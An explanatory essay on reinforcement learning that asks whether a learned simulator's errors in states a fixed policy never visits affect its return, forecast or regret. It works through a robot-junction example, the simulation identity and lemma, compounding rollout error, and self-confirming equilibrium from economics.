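# Whether off-path errors in a learned simulator matter once a policy is fixed

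## What is an off-path error, and when is a policy fixed?

A world model, or learned simulator, is a program that learns from data to predict the next state and reward after an action in a given state. Engineers use such models to train robots and game-playing agents on simulated experience, which is cheaper than real experience, and increasingly to test agents before deploying them. The predictions are usually good in situations like those the data-collecting agent encountered, but can be badly wrong elsewhere. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, presents a simulator of robot arms that visitors can steer from a web browser, and warns that if they push the arms "somewhere the training data never went, the cloth will look strange".

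Opinions differ on how much that strangeness matters. On one view, the errors cannot hurt an agent that never moves its arms into those places, because it never encounters the strange cloth. But the same group also tests agents inside the simulator, and has trained others only on its output before running them on real arms. Those agents may well move their arms into the places the first one never reached.

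### States, actions and paths

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which describes an agent interacting with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state, and the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and network messages, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. A real robot seldom observes the whole state, so its history of observations and actions takes the place of the state.

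A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so that a reward two steps away counts $\gamma^2$ times its face value. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

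The real environment has a transition rule $P$, which gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r$. The world model has learned versions of both, $\widehat P$ and $\widehat r$, and running the policy $\pi$ inside the model gives a predicted return $\widehat J(\pi)$.

Occupancy is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, define it as

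$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

where the probabilities are those of the real environment. The factor in front makes the shares add up to one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step carries a tenth of the total weight, the second nine hundredths, and so on down.

A state-action pair is on-path if it has positive occupancy and off-path otherwise. An off-path error is a wrong prediction by the world model about an off-path pair. The path depends on both the policy and the environment, so a robot following the same policy in another building takes a different path.

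### A robot at a junction

For example, a delivery robot comes to the same junction on every trip and has four options there. Each trip is a single decision, so there is nothing to discount and the return is the payoff of the chosen option. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | True payoff | Modelled payoff | Model minus truth | On the robot's path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 6 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
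| Right corridor | 10 | 2 | −8 | No |
| Going home | 3 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Ramp | −20 | 1 | +21 | No |

The robot's policy is to take the left corridor, which has the highest modelled payoff, so all of the policy's occupancy is on that option. The other three options are off-path. The modelled payoff for going home is correct, but the figure for the right corridor is far too low and the figure for the ramp is far too high, so those two are off-path errors. Every trip the robot takes has a payoff of 6, as predicted, so nothing it observes contradicts the model.

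### Why more trips do not help

More trips will not expose these errors as long as all of them go left. The reason lies in how likely a model makes a given record of experience. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, writes the probability of a record $\tau$ as a product of policy factors and model factors:

$$\Pr(\tau) = \big[\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\cdots\pi(a_H \mid h_H)\big]\times\big[M(e_1 \mid h_1, a_1)\cdots M(e_H \mid h_H, a_H)\big].$$

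Here $M$ is the model, $H$ is the number of steps, $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $e_t$ is whatever comes back, including the reward. Suppose two models agree at every pair the policy visits, as the model in the table and a fully correct model do. The policy factors are the same under both because the same policy produced the record, and the model factors are the same because the record contains only visited pairs. The record therefore has the same probability under both models, however many trips it covers, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

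Training does not solve this problem, because it rewards a model for making the recorded data likely. As Suwandi states the result, a model with the lowest possible training loss must agree with the ideal predictor on the pairs that occur in training, but the loss does not constrain its predictions on other pairs. In his smallest example, which is similar to the robot example, a safe action succeeds half the time, and the model predicts this correctly. A second action succeeds nine times in ten, but the model predicts one time in ten. If the data contain only the safe action, the model's training error is exactly zero.

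*Exploration Potential* (2016) assumes that its learning agents come to predict the value of the policy they are following, but warns that this does not mean the model converges to the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the loop through which this gap persists, in which the model yields a policy, the policy yields data, and the data revise the model. The loop can settle once the model is consistent with the data that its own policy generates.

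The argument assumes that neither model has been ruled out, but a designer can rule one out beforehand. If the robot's builder knows that both corridors have the same floor and the same length, a model with that knowledge built in will learn about the right corridor from trips down the left one. A neural network also makes predictions for pairs it has never seen, and these may be correct, but we can't tell from the on-path data whether they are.

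The other qualification is that real policies often stray now and then, and a pair with tiny occupancy is on-path by the definition above. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, work through an example in which the data-gathering policy takes a certain action with probability at most $\epsilon$. The region reached through that action has negative rewards, but the model gives part of it a reward of 20, with almost no effect on the training loss. In the robot example, the model's squared error on the ramp is $21^2 = 441$. If the robot goes up the ramp by mistake once in 10,000 trips, that error adds only about 0.04 to the average squared error. Unlike a strictly off-path error, this one would show up with enough data and attention, but in practice a training run can easily leave it uncorrected.

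### Off the path is not outside the data

So far the robot has been the model's only source of data, but the training set can also include logs from other robots. If another robot drove up the ramp and its log went into the training set, the model has had a chance to learn the −20, even though the ramp is off the first robot's path. "Off-path" refers only to the deployed policy, which can differ from the policy that collected the data.

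Current world models learn from data far more varied than any robot's own path. *OSCAR* (2026) trained its model on four kinds of robot body and on footage of people handling objects. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) pretrained its model on about 44,000 hours of first-person human video.

On-path situations can also be missing from the training data. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on over a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, then ran it on robot arms in two laboratories without collecting any data from the robots there. What those arms did was on-path by definition, but none of it was in the training data.

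Video shows what happened but seldom records which action caused it, so Gao and colleagues had to infer stand-in actions from changes between frames. They also observe that existing robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations, and that video models trained on them often fail to respond to actions the expert would not have taken. A dataset can therefore cover many states but few of the possible state-action pairs.

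*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) isolates the effect of coverage in an experiment on two tasks. For each task, two training sets contained the same 200 expert demonstrations, and each added 1,000 other episodes. In one set, these came from an early version of a policy, whose behavior was more varied, and in the other, from the final version. The same kind of world model predicted held-out episodes better when trained on the early version's data, on both tasks and at every prediction length. Because the sets were the same size, the gain came from the wider range of situations covered. The robot's model may likewise improve more from a few clumsy trips by someone else than from another thousand competent trips to the left.

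### What "fixed" leaves open

A policy is fixed when its rule for choosing actions no longer changes. Its behaviour may still vary, since the rule can be random or can depend on what has happened so far ("go left, but go home if the left corridor is blocked"). Similarly, a neural network can learn during training to adapt its outputs to recent context, and can still do so after its parameters are frozen.

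Fixing the policy is also separate from freezing the model, which means giving the model no new data while policies are trained or tested in it. Either can be done without the other. Ariq and Ahmad study a case where both are done. They run each finished policy inside a frozen learned simulator and use the predicted return as an easily computed score.

It matters more whether the policy consults a model when it acts. A reactive policy maps states straight to actions. A decision-time planner chooses each action by comparing futures predicted by its world model, as the robot arms of Assran and colleagues do. Both can be fixed (for a planner, this means fixing the model and the search procedure), but each time a planner decides, it uses predictions about actions it will not take. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts decision-time planning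 with background planning, in which an agent uses the model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. Background planning can produce a purely reactive policy, but that policy may still carry the model's mistakes because it learned from imagined experience, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*.

The line between reactive and planning agents is not perfectly sharp. The usual definition of decision-time planning requires an explicit world model, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a looser one that allows for agents that plan internally without being given a model. Whether an agent is reactive therefore depends on how it works, and the lack of a component labelled "world model" isn't enough to show that it is.

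### What it means for an error to matter

Much of the disagreement comes from four different meanings of "matter".

The narrowest meaning concerns only the policy's return. The robot earns 6 a trip, and changing the ramp's entry in the model does not change the floor of the left corridor. A slightly wider meaning includes the forecast of that return, which is also 6 for the robot and therefore correct. Someone budgeting for deliveries needs this forecast to be right, whether or not a better route exists.

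Regret measures how good a choice the policy was to begin with. It is the return of the best available policy minus the return of the policy in use. The robot's regret is $10 - 6 = 4$ a trip, which can't be detected from its earnings or its forecast.

The last meaning concerns what the model is used for next. The building may change, which is an environment shift, meaning a change in starting states, dynamics or other agents after the policy was fixed. The owner may want to update the policy, train a second robot in the same simulator, compare several routes, or estimate the odds of a rare accident. Some of these uses risk model exploitation, where the world model ranks one policy above another but the true ranking is the reverse. The table already contains several such reversals. For example, the model scores going home at 3 and the right corridor at 2, but the true figures are 3 and 10.

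The case for ignoring off-path errors is at its strongest in Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A model of limited capacity has to be wrong somewhere, so the sensible course is to spend its capacity where someone will use it. Their test is the Bellman update, which takes a guess $v$ at how good each state is and revises it by looking one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

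$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big].$$

Two models that give the same updates for all the policies and value guesses of interest are equivalent for that purpose, even if they differ elsewhere. Grimm and colleagues prove that when models come from a limited family, the one that best fits the data may not be exact for the intended use, even though another model in the family is. They require agreement at every state, but only for the actions the policies would choose there. For a single fixed policy with known starting points, the view that off-path errors don't matter goes further and also ignores the states the policy never reaches. The states it reaches and the actions it chooses there make up the path, and if a model is correct along the path, the policy will never encounter the model's errors.

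The strongest opposing case comes from economics. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) examines programs that compute how people behave in a model economy and check the solution only in situations that its own simulation visits. Here the economy's laws of motion are known and the computed behaviour is what goes unchecked, but the problem has the same structure as in the robot example. The solution is accurate on its usual path but "silently uncertified precisely where it will be read", because stress tests, welfare calculations and policy experiments all involve unusual situations. More data from the same path do not correct the off-path error. The paper likens the outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines as a state in which behaviour is optimal given beliefs, and beliefs fit everything that behaviour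 reveals but may be wrong elsewhere.

Applied to world models, the argument is that people build simulators to answer what-if questions, and a what-if question about an action the policy never takes concerns an off-path pair. One such question, what would happen if the robot went right, came up before the policy existed. The robot goes left because the model estimated the right corridor at 2.

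## Why can errors in places a policy never visits leave its results unchanged?

Once that policy is fixed, and as long as it is reactive, the model has no further influence on what the robot earns. The expected return $J(\pi)$ is an average over real trajectories. How likely each trajectory is depends on the starting state, the policy and the real transition rule $P$, and what it pays depends on the real reward function $r$. The learned versions $\widehat P$ and $\widehat r$ appear nowhere in the calculation. An engineer could raise the ramp's modelled payoff from 1 to a million, or delete the model altogether, and the robot would still earn 6 a trip. (A decision-time planner would see the new figure and drive up the ramp.)

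The same reasoning applies to errors on the path. If the model predicted 60 for the left corridor, the robot would still earn 6. But the robot's owner would expect 60, so the harder question is when the model predicts the return correctly.

### When the forecast is exact

If the model has the right starting states and is right about every on-path state-action pair, running the policy inside it produces the same trajectories as running it in reality, with the same probabilities and rewards. The imagined robot cannot leave the path, because leaving would require either an action the policy doesn't choose or a transition to which the model correctly gives zero probability.

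A result called the simulation identity makes this precise and also covers models that are wrong on the path. Let $\widehat V^{\pi}(s)$ be the return the model predicts for the policy when it starts from state $s$. Ariq and Ahmad define the model's residual at a state-action pair as

$$\widehat b^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a)-\widehat r(s,a)+\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\widehat V^{\pi}(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \widehat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\widehat V^{\pi}(s')\Big).$$

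This is the error in the reward plus the discounted error in the value of what comes next, with the model's own values as the yardstick. The identity states that the forecast error equals the residual, weighted by occupancy and divided by $1-\gamma$:

$$J(\pi)-\widehat J(\pi)=\frac{\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\widehat b^{\pi}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

To prove it, follow the policy along a real trajectory $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ and add up

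$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\widehat V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-\widehat V^{\pi}(s_t)\big].$$

Every modelled value after the first appears twice with the same power of $\gamma$, once added and once subtracted. These terms cancel, which leaves $\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-\widehat V^{\pi}(s_0)$. If rewards are bounded, the leftover term at the far end of the sum shrinks to zero. Averaged over real trajectories, the remaining expression is $J(\pi)-\widehat J(\pi)$.

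We can also average the bracket at a single step. By definition, $\widehat V^{\pi}(s_t)$ is the expected modelled reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected modelled value of the next state. Substituting this into the bracket shows that its average equals the average of $\widehat b^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$. The forecast error is therefore $\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[\widehat b^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)]$, which equals the right-hand side of the identity by the definition of occupancy, with its factor of $1-\gamma$. The cancelling step works for any function of the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) states this general form as the performance difference lemma, and choosing the model's value function as the function gives the simulation identity.

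For the robot at the junction, the residual is the true payoff minus the modelled one. It is −21 for the ramp and +8 for the right corridor, but both have zero occupancy, so neither adds to the forecast's error. The left corridor has all the occupancy and a residual of 0, so the forecast of 6 is exact.

A forecast can also be exact when the model is wrong on the path. Mistaking one next state for another costs nothing if the model gives both the same value, and positive residuals in one place can offset negative ones elsewhere. (Errors can cancel between policies as well, which matters for ranking them.)

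### Why the usual bound looks worse

Textbooks and papers more often cite an inequality called the simulation lemma, which goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Kearns and Singh wanted a guarantee for an algorithm that had not yet settled on a policy, so they required every modelled reward and transition probability to be within some $\alpha$ of the truth, at every state and for every action. The predicted return of any policy, from any state, is then within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. This guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be of the order of $(\varepsilon/(N T G_{\max}))^2$, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the number of steps that matter and $G_{\max}$ the largest possible return over those steps.

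Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form now in common use. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in any reward, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest total error in any set of next-state probabilities:

$$\big|V^{\pi}(s)-\widehat V^{\pi}(s)\big|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Both epsilons are worst-case errors over the whole environment, so an error on the ramp counts in full even if no one drives there. With a single decision and no discounting, the lemma bounds the error in the robot's forecast at 21, but the actual error is zero. A large value for this bound is therefore weak evidence that a forecast for one known policy is inaccurate.

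Kearns and Singh's algorithm models only the states where it has tried every action often enough, and sends all other transitions to a dead end with zero reward. This makes the model deliberately and grossly wrong about everything outside the known region. But rewards in their setting are never negative, so a policy's return in the full environment is at least as high as in the truncated one. If the policy never leaves the known region, the truncation doesn't change its return.

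The usual bound is also loose for a reason that has nothing to do with paths. Its proof in effect lets the model misplace a fresh $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and modelled distributions over states still overlap. At least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ of the probability agrees after $t$ steps. If $B$ stands for the right-hand side of the usual bound, this shrinks it to

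$$\big|V^{\pi}(s)-\widehat V^{\pi}(s)\big|\le\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon_T/2}\,B.$$

Take a model with correct rewards that sends 1% of the probability to the wrong state at each step, so that $\epsilon_T=0.02$, and let $\gamma=0.99$. Returns can then lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The usual bound on the error is 99, which tells the user almost nothing, while the tight one is about 50. No general bound can improve on it, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that differ by exactly this amount. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the result to work out how far ahead planning in a model is safe.)

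### How rare is "never"?

Off-path errors drop out of the identity because their weight is exactly zero, and a small weight is not the same thing. Consider a state that takes up 0.1% of the policy's discounted time, with a residual of 50 and $\gamma=0.99$. It shifts the forecast by

$$\frac{0.001\times 50}{1-0.99}=5.$$

If the policy earns about 1 a step, its return is about 100, so a state that takes up a thousandth of the policy's time can account for an error of 5%. Because the return is a sum over effectively about 100 steps, we divide occupancy, which is a share of time, by $1-\gamma$ to find a state's effect on the return. For example, a state that the policy visits only on the first step of one trip in ten has an occupancy of a thousandth, and an error of 50 there shifts the average return by a tenth of 50, or 5.

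The timing of a visit also matters. If the policy is certain to visit the same state once, but only at step 1,000, discounting reduces the shift to about 0.002. An error reached that late has almost no effect on a discounted forecast, though it may still matter to an owner who cares about step 1,000 for its own sake.

Observation cannot establish that a state's weight is zero. A state that the policy enters on 0.3% of trips has about a one in twenty chance of going unseen through 1,000 trips. The claim that results are exactly unchanged holds only if something about the environment or the policy rules the state out, such as a locked door or a controller that cannot issue the command needed to reach it.

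### A one-in-a-hundred slip

The other condition for an exact forecast is that the model is right on the path, and small failures there can have large effects. Suppose that in reality a state repeats for ever and pays 1 a step. With $\gamma=0.9$ its value is 10. The model gets the reward right but adds a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a phantom state, which the policy never reaches in reality. If the model gives the phantom state a value of $v$, its forecast $\widehat V$ satisfies

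$$\widehat V=1+0.9\,(0.99\,\widehat V+0.01\,v),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \widehat V=\frac{1+0.009\,v}{0.109}.$$

| Modelled value of the phantom state | Forecast | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| −1000 | −73.4 | 10 |

The on-path error is the same in every row. Only the value assigned to a state the policy never visits changes, and that value determines whether the forecast is perfect or absurd. Lobel and Parr prove their bound tight with the same construction, using a phantom state that gives no reward, as in the third row. A value of −1000 corresponds to a reward of −100 per step, which makes the range of rewards 101 times wider. Scaled to that range, their bound is 83.4, exactly the gap in the last row.

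The identity still holds here, but the whole gap comes from the residual at the one real state. That residual is $0.009\times(\widehat V-v)$, or about 8.3 in the last row, and dividing by $1-\gamma=0.1$ gives 83.4. The off-path value affects this on-path residual because the residual measures transition errors using the model's own values.

A second form of the identity attributes the gap to different errors. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which concerns patients on heart-support machines, uses a version from earlier work that weights errors by where the policy goes inside the model and scores next states by their true values. If the phantom state is really worth 10, the slip contributes nothing to the gap in this form, and the whole gap comes from errors the model makes after slipping. If the phantom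 state is really worth −1000, the model has its value right, and the slip accounts for the whole gap. In both cases removing the slip repairs the forecast, while correcting the phantom state's value repairs it only if the right value is 10.

Off-path errors don't affect the forecast as long as no on-path error leads the simulated policy to the states where they occur, but few learned models meet that condition exactly.

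### Long rollouts

A rollout is an imagined trajectory in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. If each step has a 1% chance of slipping off the real path, half of all rollouts have left it by step 69. After that, the model is predicting from states that may resemble nothing in its training data, and its errors tend to grow, which is called compounding error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists slight mistakes about velocity, the timing of contact and whether hidden objects still exist as possible triggers.

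*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an early example, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The agent loses 1 point per shot, gains 10 for hitting a target, and gains another 10 for hitting the column that contains its bullseye. The bullseyes slide back and forth, but the model receives only the current image, which does not show which way a centred bullseye is moving. It can predict everything else perfectly. One might expect an agent with this model to miss some bullseyes and otherwise play well.

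The version with the lowest possible one-step error was essentially useless for planning. It would draw a bullseye in the wrong place, producing an image that the real game never shows. Its next prediction, made from that unfamiliar image, contained more mistakes, and within a few steps the targets themselves tended to vanish. Another model in the same family was useful because it still gave sensible predictions from impossible images, even though it made identical errors on real ones.

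Talvitie proposes training the model on its own flawed outputs, with the real next state as the target, so that it learns to recover from its errors. The method suits deterministic environments. In a random environment, even a perfect model can sample tails when a fair coin actually lands heads, and training would treat that legitimate difference as an error.

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measures this drift in a model that generates streams of market messages. Over rollouts of 500 messages, the divergence from real data grew 3.1-fold between the first 25 messages and the last 25. Further training on the original prediction objective did not slow the accumulation, but training against a critic that scores whole sequences reduced it by 26%. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), researchers inserted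 a made-up fact into a text-based model's state. The fact persisted when the model took its own predictions as input, but its effect faded under a method that does not feed predicted states back in.

The traditional response is to keep rollouts short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the habit of stopping before about ten steps to the squared $1-\gamma$ in the simulation lemma. But Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that length itself is not the problem. They trained policies on rollouts that routinely ran for 64 to 512 steps, starting each from a recorded real state and stopping it when an ensemble of models disagreed too much. Across 33 datasets, the method was competitive with the leading cautious methods and set new best results on seven. Disagreement is only a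 proxy for error, since models trained on the same data can all be wrong together. Still, the result fits the slipping example, in which the forecast goes wrong because of where the rollout ends up.

### Where to spend limited accuracy

The identity is a reason to follow the advice of Grimm and colleagues and devote a model's limited capacity, and limited data, to the situations where the model will be used. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which situations a model should fit when no model in the available family is right everywhere.

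The simplest procedure is to collect one batch of data, fit a model to it and compute the best policy for that model. The guarantee for this procedure multiplies the model's average error by a mismatch factor, which is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If the policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, the factor is at least 100. Nobody knows the policy in advance, so the safest choice is often to spread the data evenly over all pairs, but then the factor grows with the number of pairs.

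An alternative is to collect data in rounds. In each round, half of the new samples come from a fixed exploration distribution and half from running the current policy. The method then refits the model to all the data collected so far and computes a new policy from the refitted model. The guarantee no longer includes the mismatch factor for the learned policy, only the one for whichever policy it is compared with.

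Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In the hovering task, their method reached good performance with each of three exploration distributions, while batch fitting did so with only one. Their method also eventually outperformed a controller derived from the true physics, linearised around the hover point. The linearised model is accurate at the hover point, but noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that point. The learned model was no more complex, but it fitted the states where the helicopter spent its time.

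For a policy that is already fixed, the case for concentrating on the path is stronger still. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that in a deterministic setting the forecast error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times L\times(\text{average distance between predicted and real next states on the real path}).$$

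Here $L$ measures how steeply the model's values can change between nearby states. If a robot's predicted position is off by 0.1 cm on average, values change by at most 2 per centimetre ($L=2$), and $\gamma=0.9$, then the forecast is off by at most 1.8. Data from states off the policy's path help this forecast only if they improve predictions on the path or make $L$ smaller.

In the slipping example, a state worth −1000 sits right beside the path, which makes $L$ enormous and the bound very loose. It therefore helps if the model is also accurate in the states near the path that a small prediction error could reach. Accuracy on the far side of the building is a lower priority if the model only has to forecast this one policy.

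Ross and Bagnell had a second reason to keep exploring. They were still looking for a good policy, and they warn that the search can settle on a poor one if the current policy's data outweigh the exploration data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding this. A policy that is optimal in the model has low regret if the model is accurate along the imagined paths of both that policy and the truly best policy. But no one can collect data along the best policy's path without first knowing where it goes.

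## Does an accurate forecast show that the policy was well chosen?

An accurate forecast does not show that the policy was well chosen, because it covers only the chosen option, and a good choice also depends on the alternatives. The robot's forecast of 6 per trip is exact, but the right corridor would have yielded 10.

An accurate forecast does, however, limit which errors can cause regret. Let $\pi$ be the policy with the highest predicted return and $\pi^*$ the policy that is really best, and suppose the forecast for $\pi$ is exact. Then $J(\pi)=\widehat J(\pi)\ge\widehat J(\pi^*)$, so

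$$\text{regret}=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)-\widehat J(\pi^*).$$

Regret is at most the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the best policy. For the robot, that amount is $10-2=8$, and its regret is 4. The model's error about the ramp is much larger but adds nothing to the regret, because it makes the ramp look better than it is. If the model's estimate for the ramp were 7, the robot would drive up it, get −20, and collect the data needed to correct the model. Regret lasts when the model underestimates a better option and the robot therefore never tries it.

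### Self-confirming equilibrium

The robot is in a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg defined the concept for games, where each player's beliefs are about how the others would act.

With a single agent, the environment takes the place of the other players. A policy $\pi$ and a model are in self-confirming equilibrium if the policy is optimal in the model and the model is correct on the policy's path:

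$$\widehat J(\pi)\ge\widehat J(\pi')\quad\text{for every available policy }\pi',$$

$$\widehat P(\cdot\mid s,a)=P(\cdot\mid s,a)\ \text{ and }\ \widehat r(s,a)=r(s,a)\quad\text{wherever }d^{\pi}(s,a)>0.$$

Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* that Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, requires beliefs to be correct everywhere. For a single agent, that means choosing the best policy, with zero regret. The robot's choice is therefore a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

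In games, the two concepts coincide more often than this example suggests. If there are two players, each with a single set of beliefs, and both know the odds of any chance events, every self-confirming outcome is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. The outcomes can differ when there are more players, when different people in the same role hold different beliefs, or when players have to learn the odds of chance events from experience, as an agent with a learned simulator does. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to a theorem in the 1993 paper about when self-confirming outcomes must be Nash, and proved a replacement.

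*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends self-confirming equilibrium to players who treat their models as approximations. Better feedback shrinks the set of self-confirming outcomes, but greater aversion to uncertainty does not consistently shrink it, so an agent that distrusts its model is not necessarily safer.

### Policies tried in error and policies never tried

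The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is the warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate it with a game between a peasant and a dictator. The peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and grow 4 units. The dictator then takes either 1 unit (a low tax) or all 4 (a high tax). War breaks out half the time, after planting. The dictator has committed to a high tax in wartime and a low tax otherwise. The peasant expects $\tfrac12\times 3+\tfrac12\times 0=1.5$ from planting, so he plants. The dictator collects 2.5 on average, more than she would get by committing to either tax permanently.

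An econometrician then studies the records, finds that revenue was 1 under low taxes and 4 under high taxes, and recommends a high tax every year. His figures are correct for the policy that produced them, but a peasant who expects to lose the whole crop will eat the seed instead of planting it, and revenue falls to zero.

In the self-confirming case, the mistake is to reject a good policy. Fudenberg and Levine give an example simplified from a model by Alesina and Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Investing costs 1 and brings in 2, and luck adds 1 on average whether or not he invests. Under low redistribution the citizen keeps all his income, so he invests and ends up with 2 on average. Under high redistribution he receives 1 whether or not he invests and would still bear the cost of investing, so he doesn't invest.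 The government's payoff equals the citizen's, plus a fairness bonus of 0.5 if redistribution is high.

| Policy | What the government believes | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|
| High redistribution | No investment, payoff 1.5 | No investment, payoff 1.5 |
| Low redistribution | No investment, payoff 1 | Investment, payoff 2 |

The government chooses high redistribution, expects 1.5 and gets 1.5. Its regret is 0.5 for as long as it believes that low redistribution would not encourage investment. (This is also a Nash outcome, because Nash equilibrium lets the citizen plan not to invest under low redistribution, provided he never has to carry out the plan. But he would have no reason to carry it out.)

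Fudenberg and Levine's main point is that a government can wrongly reject a good policy indefinitely because it never sees the policy's results, whereas if it tries a bad policy, the results reveal the mistake.

Small trials don't always correct a wrong belief. In another of their examples, two countries attract a foreign investor by granting monopolies. A unit of investment is worth 3 in total under monopoly and 4 under competition, but the investor's share is 2 under monopoly and only 1 under competition. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor puts everything into the other. The data therefore show welfare of zero without a monopoly and 3.3 on average with one. If both countries refused, the investor would stay in both, and each would get 4. The occasional refusals provide off-path data, but they make the wrong belief that monopolies raise welfare look better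 supported.

Reasoning can sometimes replace a trial. A government that knew the citizen's payoffs could work out that he would invest under low redistribution. Schaab and Scheidegger can similarly check untried situations because the laws of motion of their model economies are known. In one of these economies, the policy sets how much to spend on protection that makes disasters less likely. A solver that evaluates the future only under the action its policy already prescribes assigns no benefit to protection and drives spending on it to zero. When the solver also evaluates other actions, it recovers the benefit. A learned simulator lacks such known laws, except those its designers build in.

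### What the untried option costs

Laboratory games provide some evidence on the size of these losses. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects a stingy offer knows what he is giving up, but a proposer who offers more than he needs to doesn't, because he never sees the response to a lower offer. Summarising their earlier work, Fudenberg and Levine report that the proposers' unknowing losses were 3 to 5 times the responders' knowing losses. But subjects typically play only about ten rounds, and it takes several to estimate how often responders reject a particular offer, so the ratio may not carry over to an agent with thousands of trials.

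Fudenberg and Levine also compare the two mistakes in a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options. The familiar option always pays 0, and the new one pays +1 or −1 with unknown odds. In the Lucas case the agent expects the new option to be better when it is worse, and in the self-confirming case the agent expects it to be worse when it is better. The agent updates its beliefs rationally and accounts for the value of what it could learn from a trial. The table gives the discounted share of time it spends on the better option. A true average of 0.2, for example, means −0.2 in the Lucas case and +0.2 in the self-confirming case, and the expected average has the opposite sign.

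| Size of true average | Size of expected average | Discount factor $\gamma$ | Lucas case | Self-confirming case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.706 | 0.965 |

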